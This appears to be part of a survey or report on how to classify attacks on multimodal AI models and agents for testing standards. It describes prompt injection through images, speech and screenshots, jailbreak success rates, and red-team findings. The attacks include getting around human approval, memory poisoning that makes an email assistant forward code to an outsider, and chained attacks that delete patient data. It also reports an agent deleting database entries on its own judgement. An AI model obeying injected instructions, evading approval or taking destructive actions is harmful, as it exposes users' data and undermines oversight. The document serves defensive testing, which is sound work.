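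*RedPhys* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) tested both kinds of attack on 13 models that answer questions about physical scenes, such as what a car or a robot arm will do next. It used 832 questions, each with a picture, and counted an attack as successful if the model gave a wrong answer. A malicious instruction typed into the prompt succeeded 64.8% of the time, misleading text in an extra image 49.4%, and one of the pixel-change methods 48.1%.

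The two image attacks have similar success rates in those figures, but defences affect them differently. On nine of the models, a filter designed to remove pixel changes cut the success rate of pixel-change attacks from 48.1% to 42.4%, but barely affected attacks that use text shown in an image. A broader defence, which cleans both the picture and the prompt and adds a protective sentence, cut the success rate of typed injection from 65.6% to 43.9%, but the rate for text shown in an image rose slightly, from 49.1% to 50.8%. A developer could install the filter, test it with pixel changes and report better "image security" while remaining just as exposed to instructions printed in an image.

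The absolute rates overstate the attacks' effect, because the models got 32.9% of the questions wrong with no attack. The pixel-change method therefore added about 15 percentage points. Another method, which changed only a small region of the picture, had a rate of 33.0%, so it added almost nothing. A buyer who saw only "33% attack success" would wrongly conclude that this method worked.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) altered the pixels of images shown to two older open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack. Lou and colleagues found that more accurate models were generally less vulnerable, but their attack success rate includes mistakes the models would have made without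 an attack, which explains part of the relationship.

### How the choice changes the number of cells

A taxonomy can treat modality as a technique, only as a means of delivery, or as a separate axis. Suppose a tester has five ways of wording a malicious instruction, four modalities (text, image, audio and video) and three channels (the user's message, email and web pages).

If modality counts as a technique, her list has eight techniques: the five wordings, tried as text, plus "image attack", "audio attack" and "video attack". With three channels, that makes 24 cells. The printed line and the pixel change share a cell, so testing either one fills it.

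If modality is treated only as a means of delivery, attacks are classified by wording and channel alone, which leaves 15 cells. The printed line is grouped with the same words in plain text. The pixel change has no wording, so it has no cell. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injections, excludes such changes for the same reason.

If modality is a separate axis, "unreadable change" becomes a sixth technique, and the tester has 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 cells. The two invoices then share a modality but differ in technique.

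| Treatment of modality | Printed instruction | Pixel change | Cells | Coverage from text tests alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technique | "Image attack" | "Image attack" | 24 | 63% |
| Mere delivery | Same cell as typed words | No cell | 15 | 100% |
| A separate axis | Its wording, as an image | "Unreadable change", as an image | 72 | 21% |

The last column assumes that she runs only the same 15 tests in each row, trying all five wordings as text through all three channels. Treating modality as just a means of delivery is defensible for someone who studies how attackers phrase instructions, but in a test standard it would let a developer claim full coverage without showing the system a picture.

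Treating input modality as a separate axis is the best choice for a standard, since Lou and colleagues show that a defence can work in one cell and fail in the next. It also requires the most testing, though a tester can drop cells that the product makes impossible, such as audio attacks on a system with no microphone.

### Attacks that need more than one modality

Some attacks cannot be classified under a single modality. A picture and a caption may each be harmless alone but form a harmful request together. An attacker can also make the same request in several modalities at once, or put the harmful part in one and a distraction in another. *PolyJailbreak* (2025) found that, across eight models, attacks using text and images designed to work together succeeded more often than attacks that altered only the text or only the image.

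One solution is to record a set of modalities instead of one, but this increases the number of cells from 72 to 6 × 15 × 3 = 270, because four modalities have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations. Few testers could fill them all, and many of the results would be of little use.

A simpler rule is to remove one input at a time and repeat the attack. If an attack that uses text and an image still works without the image, it is a text attack. If it fails when either input is removed, it belongs in a combined category.

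This rule would change how people read some published results. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, compared text-only and picture versions of 363 jailbreak attempts. Of the picture versions, 211 (58%) paired harmful text with a harmless image, 89 put the text inside the image, and 63 paired a harmful image with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Many of the 211 "multimodal" tests would probably count as text attacks under the removal rule, because the harmful content was still in the text.

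### Screens that people and agents read differently

An agent that operates a computer may receive a screenshot, the code behind the page, or both, while its user sees only the displayed page. An agent that reads the code therefore receives any text hidden there, while the user sees nothing wrong. The user may also see a warning that appears only as an image and is missing from the text the agent extracts.

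The distinction between prompt injections and unreadable changes still applies to screenshots, even though a model may pick up lettering too small or faint for a person to notice. An attack is a prompt injection if someone could copy out the words after enlarging the image or raising its contrast. If no words emerge, it is an unreadable change. Without this rule, two testers with different eyesight could classify the same screenshot differently.

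Agents can also inspect an image in ways a person would not. Lou and colleagues tested an agent that writes code to examine parts of an image. For some attacks, the agent's tools raised the success rate by up to 8 percentage points because zooming in exposed the model to the planted content again.

These differences weaken human approval of an action as a safeguard, since the person may be looking at a different page from the one the agent received. Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures has a category for visual attacks on agents that use computers, but a test record should also include what the agent received and what a person would have seen at the same moment.

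### What tests across modalities have found

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of input modalities. It converts each of 972 harmful requests into 24 variations, including printed words, generated pictures, video and synthetic speech with and without noise, for a total of 23,328 tests. The paper reports running these tests on 11 models that accept text, sound and pictures.

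A model that cannot understand a spoken request may look safe because it gives a useless answer. Pan and colleagues therefore asked a separate, harmless question to check whether the model had understood each input, and counted only the understood inputs when calculating the attack success rate. Suppose a model understands 60 of 100 spoken requests and answers 15 of those 60 harmfully. The ordinary success rate is 15%, but the rate conditional on understanding is 15/60, or 25%. The conditional rate is a better guide to how the model will behave once it understands speech better.

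By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests in a single modality, 19.8% of those that combined text with one other modality, and 27.5% of those that combined text, sound and pictures. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open model, the figures were 17.6%, 47.3% and 60.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%, so combining modalities does not always weaken a model this much. The combined tests repeated the harmful content in each modality rather than splitting it between them, so they leave attacks whose parts are harmless on their own largely untested.

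Ford and colleagues found much smaller differences. In English, text-only attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11.6% of cases, and attacks combining text with a picture succeeded in 10.9%. The figures were 17.7% and 18.6% for GPT-5, 30.5% and 31.9% for Qwen Omni, and 55.4% and 45.5% for Pixtral Large. They counted an attack as successful if a rater judged the answer even mildly harmful. Many of the picture versions relied on harmful text, which makes the small gaps less surprising.

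On the same English prompts, GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the text tests but worse on the picture tests. GPT-4o had failed 30.1% of the text tests and 8.4% of the picture tests. The comparison is rough because raters judged the two generations in separate studies, but a developer who tracked only the text score would have missed the worse results on pictures.

Ford and colleagues also ran every prompt in Mexican Spanish. In Spanish, role-play attacks were less effective, harmful images with innocent captions were more effective, and Qwen Omni replaced Pixtral Large as the most vulnerable model. "Text" is therefore too broad a category for a product sold in several countries, and the tester also needs to record the language.

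### Whether robustness in text carries over

There is a theoretical reason to expect some attacks to carry over from text to speech. Developers train models to represent a spoken sentence and its written version similarly, so that the model can use what it learned from text. In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measure the distance between the internal representations of the two versions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They show that if the divergence is at most δ, the probabilities of an unsafe answer to the two versions can differ by at most √(δ/2). This limit is uninformative once δ reaches 2, because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

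For one attack method on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the estimated divergence was 0.02, which gives a limit of 0.10. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.84 in text and 0.75 in speech, a difference of 0.09. For a second method, the estimated divergence was 0.22 and the limit was 0.33. The score fell from 0.88 in text to 0.63 in speech, a difference of 0.25. A third method depended on careful formatting, which speech garbles. Its estimated divergence was 3.33, too large for the limit to be informative, and its score fell from 0.62 to 0.36.

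Across five models, all three attack methods were more successful on average as text than as speech. Plain harmful requests with no attack scored about 0.05 in both forms, so both refusals and weaknesses carried over between text and speech. These results suggest that a text test would be a fairly cautious guide to a model's safety with speech, but *Safety for Whom?* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Most models in that study showed better safety understanding when given a question as text than when given the same question as synthetic speech. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was the only exception.

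The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, who gave MiniCPM-o 2.6 additional safety training and retested it. The table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to requests it had understood.

| Input | Before training | After training on text only | After training on images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 15.6% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Printed words in an image, with text | 62.3% | 40.5% | 13.6% |
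| Speech, with text | 49.8% | 26.8% | 16.9% |
| Printed words and speech, with text | 61.3% | 40.1% | 25.2% |

Text training helped with every type of input, so robustness carries over to some extent. But it cut harmful answers by 63% for text and by only about 35% for printed words in an image. Training on both images and text helped much more, even with speech, which it did not include. A second pair of training sets gave a similar pattern. After text training, a text-only test would have recorded a failure rate below 6% for a model that still failed 40% of the time when the same request appeared in a picture.

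*OmniGuard* (2025) provides more favourable evidence. It describes a separate model that checks content for safety and that transferred what it had learned to modalities missing from its training. On a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms, the model scored 65.1% for audio without audio training and 64.6% with it. However, recognising harmful content is easier than resisting an instruction, so this is stronger evidence about filters than about agents.

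A standard that tests only text can support claims about text and very little else. The gap between text results and results in other modalities varies in size and even in direction, so an auditor cannot apply a fixed correction to the text result and would need at least some tests in every modality the product accepts.

A developer can build some of those tests with modest effort by converting existing text attacks into speech and printed images, provided she checks that the model still understands them. Chen and colleagues found that the best of their converted text attacks, read aloud by a speech program, averaged 0.70, while the best methods designed for audio averaged 0.62. Unreadable changes need their own tests because conversion does not produce them.

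Text-only tests are sufficient for a product that accepts only text, but a product with a text chat interface may also accept other input. The office assistant, for example, reads email, which can have images attached. Its developer should have to show that these images cannot reach the model before leaving out image tests.

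## Classifying failures by the actions an agent can take

In most of the tests across modalities, a model received a harmful request and a judge decided whether its reply was harmful. But an agent can fail even if every word it shows its user is harmless, as when the office assistant forwarded the contract and then wrote a good summary. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that produces AI benchmarks, similarly warns that agents "can compromise privacy even when their direct responses are secure" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*).

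A harmful answer usually does damage only if a person acts on it, but a contract is disclosed as soon as an assistant forwards it. A command to forward a file contains no dangerous words, so a judge can't assess it just by reading it, as they could an answer. Whether forwarding the file is a failure depends on whose it is, who receives it and what the user asked for, so a tester has to check the outgoing mail after the run. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may still forward the file because the request looks like office work.

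OWASP says in a document on scoring agent risks that agentic AI still has no widely accepted definition. Testers can mostly avoid that dispute by asking what each tool allows the system to do.

### Types of action and how to grade them

The working list below has seven types of action, each with a failure that the office assistant could commit.

| Action type | Example of a failure | What the tester inspects |
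|---|---|---|
| Read | Opens a colleague's medical letter to answer a question about lunch | The log of opened files |
| Write | Deletes the only copy of a report | The files before and after |
| Send | Forwards a contract to a stranger | Outgoing messages |
| Run code | Runs a script that came with an email | The programs started and their effects |
| Pay | Pays a forged invoice | The account's transactions |
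| Delegate | Gives another agent a task along with a password it does not need | Messages between the agents, and what the second one did |
| Remember | Saves a stranger's instruction as a standing rule | The stored memory, and later sessions |

A tool's name doesn't reliably show what type of action it performs. A "search" tool may send the user's words to an outside company, so it both reads and sends. Code is a container, like the documents and videos in the previous section, because a script can do almost anything else on the list. Labeling an action by its effects is safer, so a script that deletes files and emails a copy counts as running code, writing and sending. An agent can also fail by doing nothing, for example by never sending a reminder its user asked for. The tester can record that failure under "send" and mark it as an omission.

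These types are still too coarse, since saving a draft and wiping a customer database are both writes. Four properties distinguish actions of the same type. *Privilege* is the level of permission the action uses, such as access to one employee's mailbox or to an administrator's account. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can undo the action. *Reach* is how many people and systems it affects, which engineers often call the "blast radius". *Approval* is whether a person has to agree before the action happens. Forwarding the contract used ordinary privilege and reached only one outsider, but it was irreversible and needed no approval.

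If each of the four properties has only two levels, the seven types become 7 × 2⁴ = 112 cells. Combining these with the 72 cells for technique, modality and channel from the previous section gives 8,064, far more than most testers could fill. The grades are more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test each action. For example, a tester might try a hundred attacks on irreversible payments and five on saving drafts.

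Unlike the other three properties, approval is a safeguard around the action, and it can fail or be missing. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports an October VentureBeat survey in which 24% of respondents let agents change production systems without human review. That group also reported far more failures that weren't caught in testing. Companies that skip review may also test less carefully, so the survey doesn't show that approval would have prevented those failures.

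### Microsoft's taxonomy of April 2025

Microsoft's AI Red Team based the first version of its agent taxonomy on a failure mode and effects analysis of existing agents and agents it expected developers to build. Microsoft says the team started with failures from red teaming the company's own agents, refined the list with other groups in the company, and then interviewed outside developers.

The taxonomy has 27 failure modes, each classed as security or safety and as novel or existing. Security failures damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system, while safety failures typically harm its users or society. Novel failures occur only in agents, and existing ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

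| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | Agent compromise; agent injection; agent impersonation; agent provisioning poisoning; agent flow manipulation; multi-agent jailbreaks | Harmful content passed between agents; unfair allocation among users; loss of organisational knowledge; prioritisation that endangers users |
| Existing | Memory poisoning and theft; poisoning of targeted knowledge bases; cross-domain prompt injection; human-in-the-loop bypass; compromised or malicious functions; excessive agency; wrong permissions; exhausted resources; poor isolation; lost records of where data came from | Insufficient transparency and accountability; parasocial relationships; bias amplification; user impersonation; consent that users cannot properly understand; hallucinations; misinterpretation of instructions |

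All six novel security failures concern multi-agent systems. In agent compromise, an attacker takes over an existing agent by changing its instructions or its model. Agent injection means adding a malicious agent to the group, and impersonation means adding one that the others mistake for an existing member. Provisioning poisoning corrupts the process that creates new agents. Flow manipulation changes the order of work, for instance to skip a security check. In a multi-agent jailbreak, the agents together assemble the forbidden input, so a filter that checks the user's message for known jailbreaks doesn't detect it. "Cross-domain prompt injection" is Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection.

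The safety column includes failures without an attacker. In one of Microsoft's scenarios, an agent assigned to add entries to a database notices that storage is running out and deletes all the old entries. The deletion counts as a write with wide reach on the list of action types, and it may be irreversible.

Microsoft lists the consequences separately, as eight effects: agent misalignment, agent action abuse, denial of service, incorrect decisions, loss of user trust, impact outside the intended environment, harm to users and loss of knowledge. Separating failures from effects is good practice, but "agent action abuse" covers every case in which an attacker uses an agent's ability to act. A tester could work through all 27 failure modes, and nobody could tell from the labels whether she had tried to make the agent pay someone.

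The novel/existing distinction also helps little with testing. Microsoft classed memory poisoning as existing because a few earlier systems had memory, but that does not affect how to test for it. Like the OWASP Top 10, the list mixes techniques and weaknesses with failures, and it includes parasocial relationships, which are closer to a harm. Microsoft did warn that the list was incomplete, that some entries would not apply to every agent, and that it omitted failures inherited from the underlying model unless agents added something new to them.

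### The revision of June 2026

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* attributes the taxonomy's second version to four developments. The first was the sudden popularity of open-source agents. OpenClaw, which appeared in January 2026, gained more than 336,000 stars on GitHub. An early audit of OpenClaw found 512 vulnerabilities. Within the first week, more than 1,800 exposed installations leaked passwords or keys. OpenClaw's add-on marketplace contained 336 malicious add-ons.

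The second was the spread of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now the usual way to connect models to outside tools. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for MCP-related software in 2025. The third was that agents that operate a computer through its screen came into ordinary use, and the fourth was a year of red-team results from deployed agents.

The revision added seven categories.

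| New category | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour without altering any program file |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to another goal, without taking over the whole agent |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims a false identity or inflated permissions, and the coordinating agent does not check |
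| Computer-use visual attack | Content on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent |
| Session context contamination | Material introduced early in a session biases later steps without setting off a safety control at any one step |
| MCP or plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the protocol itself, for example through a tool's description or a server that overrides other servers |
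| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, system prompt, memory interfaces or the rules that trigger human approval |

The new entries still mix attack routes and techniques with failures. A malicious description in a third-party tool fits both the supply-chain and the MCP categories. Capability disclosure is the clearest failure mode, because its name describes what the agent did wrong. Microsoft added it because such leaks do more damage in agents than in chatbots. A chatbot that reveals its prompt mostly embarrasses its owner, whereas an agent that lists its tools shows an attacker how the system is laid out, which brings a black-box attack close to a white-box one.

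### What a year of red teaming found

The results support several of the 2025 predictions. The first version called indirect prompt injection potentially the most significant failure mode for agents, and Microsoft found that it remained the most reliable entry point. Red teamers often combined it with memory poisoning so that one successful injection also affected later sessions. The most consistently exploited failure was human-in-the-loop bypass, in which the attacker avoids the approval step or gets a person to approve something harmful. The first version predicted one form of this, in which so many requests appear that users get worn down and approve whatever they see.

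That prediction did not include other forms of bypass. Some systems let the model decide when to ask for approval, and red teamers could influence that decision. They also split a harmful operation into steps too small to need review. In several engagements, they carried out complete attacks that started from outside content and ended in stolen data or access to further systems, with no human involvement after the user started the agent. Capability disclosure was another surprise. Many of the most damaging attacks depended on details of the system's design, which the red team could often get just by asking.

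Microsoft also says that the findings falsified some predictions, but does not identify those predictions in its announcement. Agent injection and impersonation, both prominent in the first version, are missing from the reported patterns. They may have rarely worked, or the red team may have rarely tried them.

All these findings are judgements of frequency. Microsoft reports bypass at "very high frequency" and prompt injection and memory poisoning at "high frequency", but does not publish the number of engagements, attempts or successes. "Frequent" might describe both an attack that worked in nine of ten engagements and one that worked in 90 of 1,000 attempts. Red teamers also repeat methods that have worked before, which makes those methods look more common. The findings are good evidence that these failures occur in deployed agents, but a standards committee could not use them to set a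 pass mark or to decide that one category deserves twice as many tests as another.

### Mandatory tests and compliance checklists

Microsoft tells organisations to treat four of the new categories (goal hijacking, visual attacks, capability disclosure and session contamination) as "mandatory test classes" for any agent that handles production data or is exposed to the outside world. It tells red teamers that all seven new categories should be mandatory. Yet it tells people who build agents that the taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". It tells them to ask whether each category can occur in their system, under what conditions, and which control would detect or prevent it.

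The instructions sometimes conflict. For example, the first instruction requires a visual-attack test for an agent that updates a production database through typed commands, even though the agent has no access to a screen. A builder who followed the third instruction would quickly rule out visual attacks.

There is still a good argument for making the categories mandatory. Developers under pressure to release a product tend to skip optional tests, especially slow, awkward ones like tests for session contamination. The argument against is that developers can fill in a checklist without learning much. Kota points out that a company can review its privacy notice, document its retention period and provide an opt-out setting, and still miss a training job that ignores the opt-out. Of the survey respondents who test AI before release, 42% said their tests had missed failures.

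A standard could reconcile the two by requiring developers to consider every category and to test each one unless they can show why it cannot occur. The developer whose agent doesn't use a screen could then explain this in one sentence instead of running a pointless test. Marking "goal hijacking" as tested would still tell readers little unless the developer also recorded the actions involved, because redirecting an agent to write a misleading summary is a much weaker test than redirecting it to make an irreversible payment.

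### Other taxonomies for agents

NIST's November 2026 draft adds an index of attacks on agents. According to NIST, this index, like the general one, helps readers navigate the document and refer precisely to individual entries. In a presentation on the 2025 edition, Vassilev of NIST said that an index would also help companies build products that check compliance. Such products would inherit any gaps in the index. The draft's general hierarchy has no axis for what the agent did.

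OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an incident for most of its entries.

| Entry | Risk | OWASP's example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit |
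| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofed messages |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | False signals in automated pipelines |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | Polished explanations that win approval |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | Replit meltdown |

Some of these entries correspond to action types. ASI05 covers running code, ASI06 remembering and ASI07 delegation. Sending and paying have no entries and would usually come under tool misuse. EchoLeak, the data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would be a "send" in the action list, but OWASP puts it under goal hijack because of what happened to the agent's purpose.

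The OWASP list covers most of the same ground as Microsoft's revision, including supply chains, memory, goal hijacking and trust between agents. The groups overlap, which makes this agreement less significant. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name Vassilev and two leaders of Microsoft's AI Red Team among the list's expert reviewers, and say Microsoft's taxonomy refers to earlier OWASP work.

MLCommons' Agent Privacy Risk Taxonomy, a 15-page first draft published on 1 October 2026, covers only privacy. According to Rijo, it sorts the ways agents can mishandle personal information into 25 numbered vectors in five domains. A separate six-stage chain traces an incident from its trigger to the resulting harm. The taxonomy extends earlier privacy frameworks, including two from NIST, and shifts the focus from what a model has memorised to what an agent collects, keeps, passes on and does.

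MLCommons' goal is data minimisation, meaning an agent should use only the data it needs for what the user intended. Under that rule, the assistant fails as soon as it opens the medical letter, even if it never mentions the contents. Under the other lists, a privacy failure tends to count only once data leaves the system. The six-stage chain could also help investigators who disagree about whether an event was a cause, a failure or a harm, since one incident can have an entry at every stage. There are no test results from the draft yet, and MLCommons is aiming for benchmarks in 2027.

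| Scheme | Scope | Structure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Safety and security of agents | Grid of 27 failure modes, plus seven added later | In use; revised June 2026 |
| NIST | Attacks and mitigations | Hierarchy with a separate index for agents | Draft, November 2026 |
| OWASP | Security risks of agents | Flat list of ten | Published December 2025 |
| MLCommons | Privacy risks of agents | 25 vectors in five domains, with a six-stage chain | First draft, October 2026 |

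### Two labels for every attack

*DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of 1,986 single-step attacks across 349 simulated environments, such as a patient database or a retailer's fraud system. Each attack has labels for the risk it creates and the failure mode it is meant to exploit. A planning model links attacks into chains of up to five steps, carrying information from one environment to the next and trying another route when a step fails.

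The eight risks are data leakage, property loss, spreading misinformation, physical harm, violations of law or ethics, loss of availability, harmful code and producing misinformation. The nine failure modes mostly concern tool use. The table shows how often attacks with each failure label succeeded against the 12 models, which are all from 2025 or earlier and now outdated.

| Failure mode | Lowest and highest success rate |
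|---|---|
| Produces harmful content without using a tool | 0% to 100% |
| Calls a tool by mistake when information is incomplete | 0% to 100% |
| Calls a tool incorrectly before getting complete information | 50% to 100% |
| Ignores a known constraint | 37% to 80% |
| Ignores an implicit risk | 36% to 77% |
| Uses the wrong parameters | 36% to 66% |
| Uses a tool with known problems | 33% to 80% |
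| Fails to call a necessary tool | 74% to 98% |
| Trusts a tool's result without checking | 57% to 79% |

The table separates harmful answers (the first row) from harmful actions and treats failure to act as a separate category. The extreme values in the first three rows suggest that some of those rates are based on only a few attempts. Three other failure modes account for 69% of the failure labels in the library. Eight risks and nine failure modes give 72 possible combinations, but Lu and colleagues report results for each set of labels separately, so readers cannot tell which combinations they tested well.

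A more serious problem with reading the rates as failure rates is that Lu and colleagues labeled the attacks in advance and then counted how often they succeeded. A rate of 95% for "fails to call a necessary tool" therefore shows that attacks with that label usually worked, but not that the agent failed in that way. Showing that would require classifying what the agent did.

Overall attack success rates ranged from 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 83% for Qwen3-235B, and ten of the 12 models had rates of at least 62%. According to the paper's summary, more than 68% of "long-chain exploits" got past defences, but the paper defines the attack success rate as successful steps divided by attempted steps. A five-step chain that fails only at the last step would score 80%, even if the attacker never achieves the goal.

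Lu and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.5 Flash explicit instructions to refuse harmful requests, and its rate rose from 76% to 83%. Three runs without the instructions had ranged from 75% to 77%, but three runs of another model varied by seven points, so the increase is better evidence that the instructions didn't help than that they made things worse.

### Harmless steps with a harmful sum

Suppose an assistant is allowed to read the salary table and to email an outside accountant. It could then disclose everyone's pay by emailing the table's contents to the accountant. A tester who checks reading and emailing separately will pass both and miss this failure.

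One of the DREAM chains works in a similar way. The attacker asked for a list of gene-therapy patients, supposedly for a weekly audit, then made ordinary-looking requests in a second system. Later he used a patient number from the first answer to have that patient's genetic data permanently deleted. The deletion was harmful in itself, but the earlier steps made it look legitimate. Microsoft found the same difficulty in real agents. Neither the contaminating input nor any single escalation was clearly abnormal, and most systems could not analyse a whole session.

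The taxonomies handle such cases unevenly. Microsoft's "session context contamination" fits the audit example, but a series of small approvals would come under human-in-the-loop bypass. OWASP's "cascading failures" concerns a different problem, false signals that spread through automated pipelines. The list of action types works if the tester grades the sequence as a whole. Reading the salary table is reversible in the sense that it changes nothing, and emailing the accountant reaches few people, but together the two actions are an irreversible disclosure that affects every employee.

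Lu and colleagues report that five-step chains are 4.8 times as severe as a baseline estimate. The baseline multiplies by 1.19 for each step, which gives 1.19⁵ ≈ 2.4 for five steps, whereas adding five separate steps at 1.19 gives 5.95. The chains' severity is about 11.5 (4.8 × 2.4), which is only about twice the sum. When a planned chain failed, the researchers also recorded its longest successful part, so the five-step group contains only attacks that worked all the way through. The effect is probably real but smaller than the reported 4.8 times.

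Developers can also learn from a failed chain if they record where it stopped, not just that the attack failed, because the stopping point shows which barrier worked. In another case, the attacker obtained a list of employees and got one person's remote access removed, but eight further attempts failed because the next systems required a face scan or fingerprint and he had only an employee number.

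### Memory corrupted in one session and used in another

Microsoft tested this failure in 2025 on an email assistant that ran on GPT-4o and decided for itself what to remember. One email contained an instruction to forward future messages about internal code to an outside address. The testers then sent 30 ordinary emails, ten of which concerned code and called for a reply. In the first test, the attack succeeded in four out of ten cases. It failed in the other six because the assistant did not check its memory before replying. When the testers changed the assistant's standing instructions to encourage it to check, the attack's success rate rose above 80%.

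Ten cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 74%. The change to the instructions is more informative, because a developer might make it to improve the assistant, and it removed the accident that had been protecting the user. A test result for memory attacks therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test.

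Unrelated emails went through normally, so a general quality test would not have revealed the corrupted memory, nor would a benchmark that clears the memory between runs. In the action list, the failure is a "remember" in one session and a "send" in another, and the tester has to link them. If she labels only the "remember", she finds a strange note in a database but no harm. The "send" alone shows an assistant forwarding an email with no visible attacker, and she may classify it as a control incident.

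### One agent that trusts another's false claim

In a system of several agents, a coordinator usually assigns tasks to the others. Suppose one agent reads a malicious web page and then tells the coordinator that the finance department has approved a payment. The coordinator accepts this report and instructs a third agent to pay. The third agent has followed a valid instruction from the coordinator, which never saw the web page.

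In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested attacks of this kind on a six-agent system designed to resemble those that companies use. The study lists 14 attack routes: three through the user's input, four through tool output, four through messages between agents and three through manipulation of the coordinator. Even with protective instructions in their prompts, four of the six agents (67%) could be led outside their permitted scope in at least one way. Attacks through tool output succeeded in 43% of attempts.

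Four changes to the design reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Signing messages and tracking their origin cut injection between agents by 91%, and cleaning the data that passed between them cut indirect injection by 78%. Limiting each agent to the tools for its role eliminated privilege escalation, and a monitor caught 84% of the attempts that spread through the coordinator. However, a signature proves only which agent sent a message, not that the message is true. In the payment example, the first agent is genuine, so its false claim would carry a valid signature. The coordinator needs to check the approval against the finance department's records.

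Nandy's categories describe the route of the attack, and Microsoft's "inter-agent trust escalation" describes the mistaken trust, but neither records that the result was a payment. To record it, the tester can label the final action "pay", with its usual grades, and treat the message from another agent as a channel, like email or a web page. The coordinator's failure goes under "delegate" because the coordinator passed on a task without checking the authority behind it. She has to test the whole system to assign these two labels, because the third agent, if tested alone with a valid instruction from its coordinator, will make the payment and pass the test.

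## Whether different people classify the same failure the same way

A second tester might decide that every agent had followed a valid instruction, classify that payment as a prompt injection through a web page, and leave "delegate" and "pay" blank. Both testers would have run the same attack on the same system, but only the first would report having covered payments. A buyer comparing their coverage figures would mostly see differences in how they classify failures.

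*Inter-rater agreement* is the degree to which people choose the same categories when they classify the same cases independently. If agreement is low, two companies' coverage figures are not comparable, even if the categories seem sensible.

### Correcting agreement for chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases that both people put in the same category. It is too generous, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

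kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance would give, and a negative value means less than that.

Suppose two testers sort 200 incidents into "leak" and "other". The first labels 140 (70%) as leaks, the second labels 150 (75%) as leaks, and they agree on 172 (86%). If both had assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on "leak" in 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of cases and on "other" in 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5%, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is then (0.86 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.65.

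Now suppose nearly every incident is a leak. Each tester calls 95 out of 100 incidents leaks, and they give 92 the same label. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16, even though the testers agree more often than before. The low value reflects how rarely they agree on "other". At least one tester chose that label for nine incidents, but both chose it for only one.

Two people can agree on most labels and still have a much lower kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), which studies agents that trace faults in software services, two reviewers accepted or rejected 180 failure-mode labels that someone else had proposed. They agreed on 97.2% of the labels, but kappa was 0.53 because both accepted almost everything. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people applied 17 error codes to agents' work on reasoning tasks. They agreed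 on 86.8% of the yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. With 17 codes, most of the answers are presumably "no", which is easy to agree on.

Some researchers therefore also report an adjusted kappa. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does this for labels that are mostly "correct". With two categories, the adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus one. The testers who agreed on 92 incidents would score 0.84 despite failing to agree on the rare category. That category may be the one that matters for a test standard, so it is better to publish the raw counts alongside whichever coefficient the tester prefers.

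### PIAtlas and its six classes

Stavros Damianakis and Konstantinos Psounis of the University of Southern California published *SoK*, the catalogue of prompt injections that leaves out unreadable changes to images, in October 2026. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts attacks by *construction*, meaning how the attacker builds the injected text. Construction does not include the request in the text or how the text reaches the model.

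The classes come from a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction it comes across. In this account, the model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in its situation and chooses a form of response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and an attacker can change any one part while asking for the same thing, so each part defines one class.

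| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating the system's own format | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How easily a filter can read the text | 5% | 69% |
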